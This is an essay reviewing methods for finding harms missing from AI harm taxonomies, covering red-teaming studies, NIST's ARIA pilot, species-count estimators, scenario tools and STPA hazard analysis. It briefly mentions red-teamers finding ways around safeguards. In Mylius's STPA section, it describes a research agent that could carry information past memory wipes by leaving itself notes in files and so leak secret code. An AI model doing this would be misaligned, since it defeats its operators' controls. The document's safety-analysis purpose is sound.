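Some teams use a harm taxonomy they didn't choose, because they reuse a red-teaming dataset that reflects its makers' definition of harm. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design and evaluate red-teaming datasets. Some had built their datasets from scratch, while others had repurposed existing ones. HarmBench, for example, follows a standard taxonomy that includes violence, hate and self-harm, so a team that reuses its prompts also misses the harms they leave out.

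Feffer and colleagues measured how much red-teaming instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 examples of red-teaming, 38 by people and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways, including length, breadth and whether they defined harm. They then took five real sets of instructions and had a model rewrite them to name physical, psychological or autonomy harm, three categories from the taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues. Each of the 45 resulting versions named a whole category, a subcategory or one specific harm. An attacking model used each version to make 100 attempts on each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 produced a response that another model could score.

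Changing which harm the instructions named shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, almost as much as changing the target model (1.31). More detail didn't consistently help:

| Harm named | Whole category | Subcategory | One specific harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |

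Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate (15.1%) than those that did not (18.7%). The researchers did not add or remove the definitions themselves, so other features of the original instructions may explain the difference. If definitions do lower the success rate, organisers face a trade-off, because clear definitions also help people classify cases consistently. They could avoid it by giving the definitions only to the people who sort the findings.

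Feffer and colleagues conclude that the design of a red-teaming exercise largely determines its coverage, and that an exercise cannot establish the absence of harms it was not designed to test for. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how often attempts at a named harm succeeded, not how many different harms turned up. But the conclusion needs little experimental support when a team is told to look for one kind of harm.

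### The CAMLIS exercise and NIST's risk categories

In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI evaluations, and NIST, the American standards agency, organised an exercise to test a taxonomy as well as some AI systems. It took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise with an online qualifying round open to any adult living in the United States. 457 people enrolled, and the organisers picked the conference team from the 30 highest scorers and divided it in two. The red-teamers tested office software and models from four companies. They had to make the systems produce harmful or prohibited outputs in six risk categories, and then judge how useful NIST's list of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was for this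 kind of work. The list has 12 categories, so about half of it probably went untested.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, reports that about 40 participants found 139 new ways around AI systems' safeguards in two days. Some of NIST's categories reportedly proved too vague to be useful in practice. According to the article, NIST never published the finished report, and people familiar with it told WIRED that this was to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment.

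The complaint about vagueness is useful because assessors need categories specific enough to act on. But the article does not name the vague categories, and a vague category is a different fault from a missing one. The figure of 139 is even weaker evidence about completeness because it counts ways around safeguards, so 50 ways of producing the same harmful content would add 50 to the total without adding a kind of harm. The red-teamers were also assigned their categories, so they had little reason to report anything else.

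Kennedy and colleagues wanted public participation partly because critics say that companies' own red teams favour developers' categories of harm over those that users might suggest. Recruiting widely can help correct this only if recruits can suggest their own categories. Humane Intelligence's exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority later that year covered nine countries and languages, but the organisers had again chosen the type of harm in advance, in this case bias. Participants could still show what bias looks like in places that most tests ignore.

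### New categories from Microsoft's red teams

Microsoft's AI red team makes a stronger claim for open-ended work in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on more than 80 operations covering over 100 products by October 2024. The team starts with the harm a product might do where people will use it, then works backwards to how that harm could happen. They distinguish this from benchmarking, which can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. When a model gains an unfamiliar ability, the red team explores it and helps define new categories of harm.

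Bullwinkel and colleagues' main example is an operation that tested whether a persuasive model could run scams automatically. The method was new, but Weidinger's 2022 taxonomy already listed fraud as an anticipated risk. Their experience makes it plausible that red-teaming can expose missing categories, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because they do not count how many of their findings fell outside existing lists.

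*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), another Microsoft project, describes more fully how a team can derive categories from what it finds. Red-teamers and disabled people tried out several models and noted what went wrong, without starting from a taxonomy. More than 100 disabled people also took part in five one-hour workshops. The team then sorted the problems into 12 categories. It kept a category only if the harm was observable in models' answers and disabled contributors recognised it as meaningful.

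One category is "digital strain", which covers answers so long or inconsistently formatted that they overload people who have certain cognitive conditions. Another covers answers that reinforce harmful patterns of behaviour. For instance, someone afraid to leave the house might ask what could go wrong outside and get a comprehensive list.

Kim and colleagues compared their findings with the taxonomy of sociotechnical harms by Shelby and colleagues. They judged that it covers several of the new categories, but too generally for testing. Most of the harms that researchers found on Reddit likewise fit into the MIT taxonomy only at a level too general to test. In both cases, open-ended searching mainly showed which broad categories needed to be divided.

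The team wrote 175 prompts from the 12 categories and gave them to three models. Two annotators judged each of the 525 answers and disagreed about 143 (27%). Ordinary questions with no hostile intent produced harmful answers 13.9% of the time. For example, a model told a blind person to check whether an egg was cooked by touching the hot pan. A prompt's apparent harmfulness explained only about 1% of the variation in whether the answer was harmful, so red-teamers who concentrate on alarming prompts will miss many harmful answers to innocent ones.

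### Why adversaries miss over-reliance, slow harms and social effects

A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine knows the dose is wrong and won't take it, so the test doesn't reproduce over-reliance, which requires a user who doesn't know. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that most AI safety research assumes an adversary, though they think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an adversary extracts it.

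Red-teamers also tend to stop too early to observe harm to a person. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so nobody learns whether or how people would use it. If a model gives a wrong dose, for example, red-teamers record a bad answer but get no evidence about how many patients would have believed it.

Slow psychological harm may never appear as a bad answer. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examines emotional dependence on AI companions and accompanying harms such as distress, sadness and loneliness. The most common combinations of dependence and harm involved users who treated the chatbot as a genuine companion (27 cases) or shared their private lives with it (26). One woman felt bad after a conversation with a chatbot made her realise that she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. A red-teamer might well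 have found nothing wrong with that conversation. The counts show that dependence and harm occurred together, but don't establish that one caused the other. A red-teaming exercise lasting an afternoon would be unlikely to detect either the dependence or the harm.

Social effects are even harder to find through red-teaming, because they may not be visible in any single conversation. If publishers replace illustrators with generated book covers, illustrators lose work even though each cover may be harmless. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the problem to red-teaming's military and security origins, which encourage teams to think of a threat as a hostile person and so give less attention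 to harms such as the marginalisation of a dialect.

Red-teamers can partly compensate by imitating ordinary users. Microsoft's team has played users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, and is writing guidelines for these tests with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. It also checked an image generator for gender bias using prompts that didn't specify anyone's gender, such as a secretary talking to a boss. The team generated 50 images from each prompt and labelled them by hand, because evidence of bias would come from a pattern, such as a female secretary in all 50 images, rather than from a single picture.

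An expert red-teamer who pretends to be distressed can judge whether a reply seems unkind, but cannot report whether it would make things worse for someone who really is distressed. Red-teamers also cannot always find out what real users would consider harmful. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, describes practitioners who must handle conflicting views of harm without enough guidance or user research.

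Majumdar and colleagues propose extending red-teaming to every stage of a system's life, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, the team would ask how users might come to rely on the system too much. This could catch more social harms, but like tabletop exercises, it depends on people's ability to imagine them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an earlier review led by Feffer, warned that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

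### What ordinary users added in NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) adds ordinary users to the process. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to its pilot. The pilot had three levels. In model testing, evaluators gave each application a fixed set of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to make it break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an everyday purpose.

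Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without revealing the plot, planning meals around someone's dietary needs, and planning a trip. Red-teamers tried to get spoilers, recipes with prohibited ingredients or invented travel information. Field testers asked whatever they wanted about a programme, a meal or a journey, and stopped when they felt they had enough information. They also had a session on any topic they chose.

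Annotators labelled 508 conversations, and the testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the results into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It gives these scores for three applications as examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red-teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

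NIST warns against comparing the applications because their tasks differed. However, the highest score in each row came from a different kind of test. An assessor who used only red-teaming would have seen the most worrying result for the travel planner but not for the other two applications.

The television guide shows what field testing added. Annotators gave its conversations similar scores whether they came from red-teamers (3.75) or field testers (3.58). The difference came from the questionnaires, where red-teamers' answers scored 3.34 and field testers' scored 5.00. Field testers reported no spoilers, for a score of 0, but they gave the guide 5 out of 10 each for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. NIST didn't ask red-teamers about those qualities, so part of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Being able to ask these questions is also an advantage of field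 testing, because people can only say whether a product met their needs if they came to it with a need.

The pilot could have measured over-reliance more directly. Field testers answered a questionnaire about whether they trusted the application and whether they would cook the meal or take the trip it recommended. Matching those answers to the annotators' labels would show how often people intended to follow bad advice. According to NIST's design documents, field testing should show what content people were exposed to, and how often and for whom it had a good or bad effect.

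The pilot was less suited to finding missing categories. The spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, the meals for harms from personalisation such as bias, and the travel plans for confident falsehoods. NIST's team had selected impacts that could arise in several sectors, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. But the red-teamers were also asked, in a questionnaire, whether they had produced harmful outcomes outside the original scenario and, if so, what kind. Their answers can help show whether a list is missing categories, and organisers of any category-based exercise could add this question with almost no extra work.

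Short sessions about recipes also could not reveal dependence that takes months to develop. An evaluation of an AI companion would need to follow the same users for months, preferably alongside similar people who did not use one. According to a design document, ARIA may later expand to broader risks, such as effects on the workforce. In September 2026, NIST released a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

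### What it means when a red team finds nothing

When red-teamers find no examples of a harm, the value of that result depends on how common the harm would be if the system were unsafe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this by comparing two possible rates of harm, an elevated rate *p*ᵤ and an acceptable rate *p*ₛ. If *n* independent tests find nothing, the evidence is:

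Λ = [(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

A Λ of 1 means the result is equally likely at either rate and so provides no evidence. A value near 0 strongly favours the acceptable rate. Suppose a team runs 520 tests and finds nothing. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, Λ is about 0.07, so the clean result is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of a practical size can give good evidence about common harms but not about very rare ones.

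The formula also applies to a harm that is missing from the list. If nobody tested for it, *n* is 0 and Λ is 1, no matter how many tests the team ran in other categories.

Making the tests more aggressive doesn't necessarily help. Kaur points out that a method can't distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones if it succeeds against both 90% of the time. These calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use, and that assumption is least likely to hold for the harms that adversaries tend to miss.

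### Estimating how many kinds of harm remain unseen

A team that searches without a list can use how often its findings repeat to estimate how much it has missed. The methods come from problems such as counting species, where a naturalist who keeps catching butterflies of new species has probably not seen every species. According to *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025), Good and Turing's work on the problem came out of code-breaking in the Second World War.

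Suppose a red team records 400 harmful outcomes of 40 kinds. It has seen 12 kinds once and six kinds twice. Good-Turing estimates the chance that the next finding will be of a new kind from the number of kinds seen once, *f*₁, and the number of findings, *n*:

f₁ / n = 12 / 400 = 3%

This works because each finding can be treated as if it had come last and compared with the other 399. Twelve of the 400 findings are the only one of their kind, so each of them would have been new if it had come last. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the chance of a new kind on the next draw equals the combined probability of all the unseen kinds, which is called the missing mass.

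Chao's estimator gives the number of kinds. It also uses *f*₂, the number seen exactly twice:

40 + f₁² / 2f₂ = 40 + 144 / 12 = 52

The team should therefore expect at least 12 more kinds. The estimate is a minimum because some kinds may be so rare that they barely affect the counts. Together, the two results imply that the 12 unseen kinds have a combined probability of 3%, or about 0.25% each, so an average one would turn up about once in 400 findings.

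Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists instead. Suppose two teams search separately. One finds 30 kinds of harm, the other finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's kinds. If it found half of all the kinds that exist, its 20 kinds imply a total of 40:

30 × 20 / 15 = 40

Between them, the teams have seen 30 + 20 − 15 = 35 kinds, which leaves about five unseen.

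Good-Turing and Chao both assume that findings are independent draws from the same source. Red-teamers often break this assumption, because someone who finds a weakness usually tries variations on it. Suppose 200 of the 400 findings are one person's variations on a common harm. Counting those as one finding leaves 201, and the estimated chance that the next finding is new doubles to about 6%.

How reviewers sort the findings also affects the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good-Turing to the output of language models, notes that treating paraphrases as different items inflates the number seen once. Suppose a reviewer decides that six of the 12 harms seen once belong to common kinds. That leaves 34 kinds, with six seen once and six seen twice, and Chao's estimate falls from 52 to 37. If a reviewer instead puts all 12 under "other" and treats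 that as one kind, no kind has been seen only once. Good-Turing then gives a 0% chance of finding anything new, even though those 12 harms are the ones that might need new categories.

A Good-Turing estimate also depends on who does the searching. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) apply the formula to software faults. The result describes what an automated tool will find next if the tool found the earlier faults, or what the next user will encounter if users reported them. A red team's 3% therefore applies to the red team's next finding, and the figure for patients who use a hospital chatbot could be much higher or lower.

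The data must also record every encounter. Many published lists merge duplicate reports, so each kind of harm appears only once, which would raise the Good-Turing estimate to a meaningless 100%. The CAMLIS total of 139 has a similar limitation because it doesn't show how often each kind of harm occurred, which these formulas require.

The estimate that Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe as a cautious upper bound is cautious only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common faults and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, compared with a true figure of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true figure in only 53% of samples. Teams running small exercises should therefore report a range around the estimate.

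Capture-recapture also assumes that the teams search independently, agree on when two findings are the same, and study a system that does not change in the meantime. At least one team must also be about equally likely to find every kind of harm. Real harms vary considerably in how easy they are to find, so both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

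Shared blind spots have the same effect. Suppose the system causes 60 kinds of harm, but 20 of them appear only after months of use and neither team tests for more than a day. Of the other 40, the first team finds 30 (three-quarters) and the second finds 20 (half). If the teams work independently, they will have about 15 in common (¾ × ½ × 40), and the formula again gives 40. That is the correct number of harms that a one-day test can find, but it leaves out a third of the total. More one-day tests would not correct this. They would eventually find each of the 40 several times, and the Good-Turing and Chao estimates of what remained would then be zero too.

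A second list from different people, such as long-term users, has a better chance of including the other 20. But users and red-teamers tend to notice different things, and if their lists overlap too little, the estimate will be too high. If the users reported 20 kinds, and only five were among the first team's 30, the formula would give 30 × 20 / 5 = 120, twice the true number. The 15 kinds that only the users reported would be more useful to an assessor than this estimate, because the assessor could check each one against the taxonomy.

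## Tabletop exercises, scenario writing and hazard analysis

A team can use scenario writing, tabletop exercises and hazard analysis to look for harms while it is still deciding what to build, because these methods need only a description of a system, rather than the working system that red-teaming and field testing require. In scenario writing, people or language models invent stories about how a system might hurt someone. In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through an imagined emergency as it unfolds. In hazard analysis, which comes from safety engineering, analysts consider how each instruction that keeps a system safe could go wrong. All three can reveal harms that a taxonomy lacks, but only if someone compares the results with the taxonomy, which researchers have seldom done.

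### Tools that help developers imagine harms

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that generates examples of harm from a short description of an AI system. A language model lists the people and organisations that the system could affect, including those affected indirectly, such as a job applicant's family. The user supplies a list of ways the system might misbehave. The tool then makes a grid, with a row for each person or organisation and a column for each misbehaviour, and writes an unfinished story for every cell. For a hiring system, one story is about a qualified applicant whom the system has wrongly rejected. Crowd workers and a language model complete each story by describing the harm that follows.

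The team tested AHA! on five uses of AI, including hiring, loans and disease diagnosis. Together, 98 crowd workers and GPT-3 produced 4,113 examples of harm. The people and the model came up with similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, so using both gave a more varied set. Nine responsible AI professionals reviewed the results and found harms they believed they would not have thought of themselves.

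That comparison is with what the professionals imagined, not with a published list. A harm that surprises an experienced reviewer may already have a category in Weidinger's taxonomy. The grid also had no cell for a system that works properly and still puts people out of work, because every column in these trials was a misbehaviour. Adding a "works as intended" column would fix this.

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) came closer to testing a taxonomy. It describes a tool of the same name for people who build applications by prompting a language model. The tool shows news reports of related incidents and a branching diagram of possible uses, the people each use could affect and the harms they might suffer. Users can edit and extend the diagram. Wang and colleagues compared the tool with a document that combined Microsoft's guide to modelling harms with the 20-category taxonomy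 by Shelby and colleagues.

The 42 participants first listed harms from an email summariser without help. Next, 14 of them used Farsight to think about a different system, 14 used a simpler version of it and 14 used the document. Finally, everyone listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, Farsight users listed 2.4 more harms than they had at first, and users of the simpler version listed 3.0 more. The average for those who used the document hardly changed (−0.1).

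Seven raters scored all 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which tool, if any, each participant had used. The scores did not differ significantly between tools, but the raters barely agreed with each other (average weighted kappas were 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so this is poor evidence that the harms found with each tool were equally likely and severe.

The study doesn't show that Shelby's taxonomy is incomplete, because Wang and colleagues measured how many harms people listed and how likely and severe those harms were, rather than how many fell outside the 20 categories. Sorting the 989 harms into those categories would be a useful test of its completeness. They suspect that the document was tiring to use, and they tested it as a whole, so its length may have mattered more than its categories. Several participants liked the taxonomy as a "mental checklist",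 and some began to think more about under-represented groups. Farsight's users more often went on to consider misuse and harms that lead to other harms.

Tools of this kind can also inherit the gaps in incident records. Farsight takes its news reports from the AI Incident Database. According to *RiskLens* (2026), a similar tool called BLIP collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

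### Scenarios written by the public

Ordinary people can write the stories themselves, without first seeing a list of harms. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) asked EU residents for stories of about 300 words on how generative AI might damage the news five years in the future. After removing stories that were off topic or probably written by AI, the researchers grouped the harms in the remaining 119 into themes. Of these stories, 35 came from news consumers, 41 from content creators and 43 from technology developers.

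Each group noticed things that the others missed. Only content creators wrote about the blurring of journalism and advertising, only developers wrote about freedom of expression, and only consumers wrote about people growing tired of the news. A team that asks only developers to imagine harms will probably miss some that content creators or consumers would notice.

Kieslich and colleagues report that some of the harms were missing from earlier assessments, including Weidinger's. Their main example is economic pressure on people who work in news and the moral compromises that result. In one story, a newsroom gives up on solid reporting and races to publish first. But Weidinger's taxonomy already included damage to creative workers' livelihoods, so the economic pressure looks more like a subdivision of an existing category. The pressure to act against one's professional standards seems more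 likely to be new.

A second study, *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), applied the same method to personal chatbots. It analysed stories by 106 people in the United States, who could write about good or bad effects. Harm to individuals appeared in 40 stories and harm to society in 26. Some writers worried about what would remain distinctively human once chatbots could write and create. The researchers consider this a category missing from earlier assessments, which mostly cover tangible, measurable risks. It overlaps with MIT's subdomain on the devaluation of human effort, but a writer can feel that something has been lost even while keeping their income and audience.

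One participant described people abandoning religion because of chatbots. No MIT subdomain fits this well. It is a gap in the taxonomy only if a decline in religion is a harm rather than just a change, and believers and non-believers may well disagree about that.

Both studies are fairly good tests of a taxonomy because the participants saw no categories while writing. The researchers did know the existing frameworks when they grouped the harms, so they may have put unusual harms under familiar headings. AI-written stories are a less independent check, because models are trained on the published taxonomies, and they were difficult to keep out. In the chatbot study, 14 people withdrew after the researchers told them their stories looked machine-written.

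### A list that stopped growing too early

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, used language models to generate possible consequences of new products and then had people look for what was missing. They used the Futures Wheel, a method in which participants start with a new technology and repeatedly ask what would happen next. Six copies of a model, given attitudes ranging from alarmed to enthusiastic, each generated three rounds of consequences. The team ran this 30 times for each of four products: a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app that matches people who want to die with providers of assisted dying.

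The number of different risks and benefits stopped growing after about 20 runs, which a builder could mistake for a sign that the list was complete. Seven specialists reviewed 85 of the risks, covering every product except the companion chatbot, and added 19 more. The model's list had missed about 18% of the risks then known (19 of 104). A stricter judge might merge some of the additions with risks already on the list, which the specialists considered broad.

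One specialist asked what would happen if a child told the toy about being abused and no adult ever heard of it. Others pointed out that children might grieve when a manufacturer discontinued the toy, much as Reddit users grieved for withdrawn AI companions, and that discarded toys would add to electronic waste. Environmental harm was almost absent from the output of all three models the team tried, so more runs would probably not have helped. A list of harms may therefore be incomplete even when repeated searches stop adding to it.

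People working without AI help did not outperform the models overall. Experts recruited online listed only 7 to 17 risks per product, and people without expertise listed 14 to 20. Neither group raised political or economic concerns. The specialists made their 19 additions in response to an existing list, which suggests that asking experts to find gaps may work better than asking them to start from nothing.

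### Tabletop exercises and team workshops

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to decide which crews work each shift and where they wait for calls. In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator might announce that it is a snowy Friday night, the system has moved two crews out of a rural district, and a coach has just crashed there. Managers, dispatchers and crew members would then say what they would do.

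To test the response plan, the facilitator would ask who can overrule the system and how quickly a neighbouring service could send help. A group can perform perfectly in this exercise even if its taxonomy has large gaps. The facilitator would test a list of harms by asking who could get hurt and how, including people far from the crash, and then comparing the answers with the list.

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two exercises of the first kind in 2024 with AI companies and other partners. It drew on them for a playbook on sharing information about AI security incidents, which it published in January 2025. The exercises helped participants prepare to work together during an attack, but they were not designed to reveal whether a taxonomy lacked a category for grief or job loss.

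Organisers of an exercise meant to test a taxonomy should not show it to participants until the end, and should let them write down their ideas before discussing them. In ordinary brainstorming, people have to wait for others to finish speaking and may keep quiet for fear of being judged (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*). For example, a junior crew member might know how a work schedule hurts people but never say so in front of a manager.

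Govers and colleagues also tested whether AI could help teams brainstorm the effects of AI systems. They used workshops rather than tabletop exercises, with 54 participants across ten sessions. AI help improved the quality of the assessments for a companion chatbot but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys. Ambulance scheduling is closer to the kidney system because specialists hold much of the relevant knowledge. Newer models may do better, but for now an ambulance service running such an exercise would be unwise to use a chatbot in place of its dispatchers.

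### System-theoretic process analysis, step by step

Traditional hazard analysis often starts with component failures. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), for example, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the effects. Khlaaf explains that this approach suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at measurable rates, better than software, whose failures come from its design. The approach also misses accidents in which every component works as intended.

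System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is instead based on the idea that accidents happen when no person or mechanism keeps a system within safe limits. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail and defence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) divides it into four stages, the first of which covers both losses and hazards. The ambulance example, with invented details, shows how it works.

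The analyst first names the losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Here the losses might be a patient dying or getting worse while waiting (L1) and a crew member getting hurt (L2).

The analyst then identifies the hazards, which in STPA are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. One hazard is that a district has too few crews for its emergencies (H1), which can lead to L1. Another is that an exhausted crew is on duty (H2), which can lead to either loss, for instance if the crew has to drive on icy roads. Reversing each hazard gives a safety rule, such as "exhausted crews must not be on duty".

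In the second stage, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. Managers set targets for the scheduling system. The system assigns crews to shifts, a duty manager approves the schedule, and dispatchers send crews to calls. Crews report sickness and tell the dispatchers when they have finished.

The third stage is to find unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the instruction that assigns a crew to a shift, the results might be:

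| How the instruction could be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The system assigns no crew to a district on an icy night | H1 |
| Giving it causes a hazard | The system assigns a crew that has had too little rest | H2 |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The system moves a crew away before its replacement arrives | H1 |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The system keeps a crew on standby for 16 hours | H2 |

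This diagram has four kinds of instruction (setting targets, assigning, approving and sending), so the analyst has 4 × 4 = 16 questions to answer. As with STRIDE, a reviewer can check that the analyst didn't skip any.

In the last stage, the analyst looks for causal scenarios, which Mylius calls loss scenarios, to explain how each unsafe action could occur. For example, the system could assign a tired crew even if it has a rule that crews need 11 hours of rest. Suppose a crew is due to finish at 19:00 and start again 11 hours later, at 06:00, but a queue at the hospital keeps them until 21:30, leaving only 8.5 hours. The crew tells the dispatchers, but the scheduling system uses the planned finishing time and keeps them on the 06:00 shift. The crew then starts work exhausted, even though the rule is sensible, the software follows it correctly and everyone has done their job.

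The analyst can also ask why the duty manager would approve that schedule. Perhaps the system marks it as meeting the rest rule, and after months without a problem the manager no longer checks. Or perhaps crews who report tiredness tend to get worse shifts, so they have stopped reporting it. Sending real finishing times to the scheduling system would address the first cause, while the second requires the service to change how it treats its staff.

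### What STPA adds to a list, and what it takes from one

No general taxonomy would include "the scheduling system uses planned finishing times". The problem comes from a missing connection between two parts of one ambulance service, and other services might not have this problem. MIT's subdomain for lack of capability or robustness is broad enough to cover it, but would hardly lead an assessor to check the finishing times. STPA can find such problems because the analyst works from the structure of a particular system.

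In 2023, Rismani and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to image generators, covering the preparation of training data, the connections between models and the use of the finished product. They found social and ethical hazards as well as technical ones, though neither method was designed for this. Mylius reports that two Google engineers, working part-time for five months, used STPA to find defects in a service. Finding these defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

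Mylius also applied STPA to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to leak secret code. One safeguard wipes the agent's memory between tasks, but the agent can also save files, which it needs to do for its work. By considering how file requests could be unsafe, Mylius found that the agent could leave itself notes in the files and so carry information from one task to the next. Someone who checked the memory wipe and the file storage separately might have approved both.

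These findings are mostly hazards and causes, so they don't necessarily reveal a gap in a taxonomy of harms. If the tired crew crashes, "physical injury" covers the result. STPA reveals a missing category only if one of the losses doesn't fit any existing category, and the analyst chooses the losses at the start of the analysis.

Suppose the scheduling system often changes shifts at short notice, and crew members with young children have to resign because they can't find childcare. The analysis above includes only harm to patients and injuries to crews, so an analyst considering a late change would see that every district still has enough crews and that everyone is rested, and move on. The analyst could answer all 16 questions without identifying the resignations.

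The company example has the same limitation. All six losses are to the AI company, such as stolen intellectual property, damage to its reputation and fines. If the stolen code helped somebody attack a hospital, the patients' injuries would enter the analysis only through their effect on the company. Mylius notes that a full analysis might include other people's losses, such as damage to national security.

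A harm taxonomy is therefore useful at the start of STPA, as a source of possible losses to consider. The ambulance service could take a broad taxonomy and ask, for each category, whether the scheduling system could cause that harm to patients, crews or anyone else. A category for worse working conditions would probably lead it to the childcare problem. But the hazard analysis may miss any harm that the taxonomy omits, so the service should also ask crews and patients what they could lose. The diagram shows the crews but not their children, so it can prompt only some of these questions.

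### How the EU Code combines a fixed list with a search

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it and make the most capable models to always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code doesn't rely on this list alone.

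Companies must also search for other systemic risks. They first list the risks that their model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider what is known about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and sources of these risks and decide which are systemic.

Combining the four named risks with a search for others is sensible. The named risks give the regulator a minimum that is easy to check, and a company can't leave one out just because its staff consider it far-fetched. The search gives the company a reason to find risks that are missing from the Code, but it is much harder to check, since a company that finds no further risks may have searched thoroughly or hardly at all. A regulator could also ask which candidate risks the company rejected and why. A long list of rejections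 with reasons would be some evidence of a real search.

The Code also requires companies to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. They do this after searching for risks, so it mainly adds detail to risks already found. Scenario writing could also be useful earlier. *Scenario-based sociotechnical envisioning (SSE)* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026) proposes it as a way to make systemic risk assessments more inclusive and to identify effects before they occur.

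Even a thorough search under the Code would miss some harms, because the Code covers only systemic risks. Fröhling and colleagues adapted its definition for their agents, describing a systemic effect as one that is significant for markets or society and can spread along the chain of businesses that use a model. The ambulance crew's lost sleep would be too local to meet that definition.

### A proposal: compare groups with and without the taxonomy

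Most of these methods could test a taxonomy more directly with a change in design. The design proposed here is not an established procedure. Organisers would recruit people who know the ambulance scheduling system or could be affected by it, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would get the same description of the system, the same instructions and the same amount of time. One group would also get the taxonomy, while the other would work without any list and should include nobody who already knows the taxonomy well.

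Everyone would work alone and record who might suffer each harm and how, as Farsight's participants did. An editor would then remove wording copied from the taxonomy, merge duplicates and mix the two sets. Without knowing which group had produced each harm, raters would decide whether it was within scope and whether it fitted a category well, loosely or not at all. The organisers should write the rules for these judgements beforehand and let the raters practise, because Farsight's raters agreed so little.

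| Who finds the harm | Does it fit a category? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group without the taxonomy | No | A category is missing, and the list may have drawn attention away from it |
| Both groups | No | A category is missing, but people notice the harm anyway |
| Only the group without the taxonomy | Yes | The category exists but is too broad or obscure to bring the harm to mind |
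| Only the group with the taxonomy | Yes | The taxonomy helped |

Suppose the group without the taxonomy finds 60 different harms, six of which fit no category, and the group with it finds 70, only one of which fits none. The blind comparison would show that the taxonomy helped people find more harms but probably discouraged them from looking beyond its categories, much as the shortened fault trees did with cars that would not start. A simple count would show only the first effect. Given that result, the service could have people work without the taxonomy first and consult it afterwards. The professionals who reviewed AHA! disagreed about whether to use that tool at the start or as a second check, and this comparison could help settle the same question for a taxonomy.

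The groups need to be fairly large, because with small groups a harm could easily appear on only one list by chance. If one person in 20 would think of a particular harm, a group of 14, the size of each group in the Farsight study, would miss it about half the time (0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49). A group of 60 would miss it about 5% of the time. If people work in teams, each team counts as one participant in this calculation, because its members influence each other.

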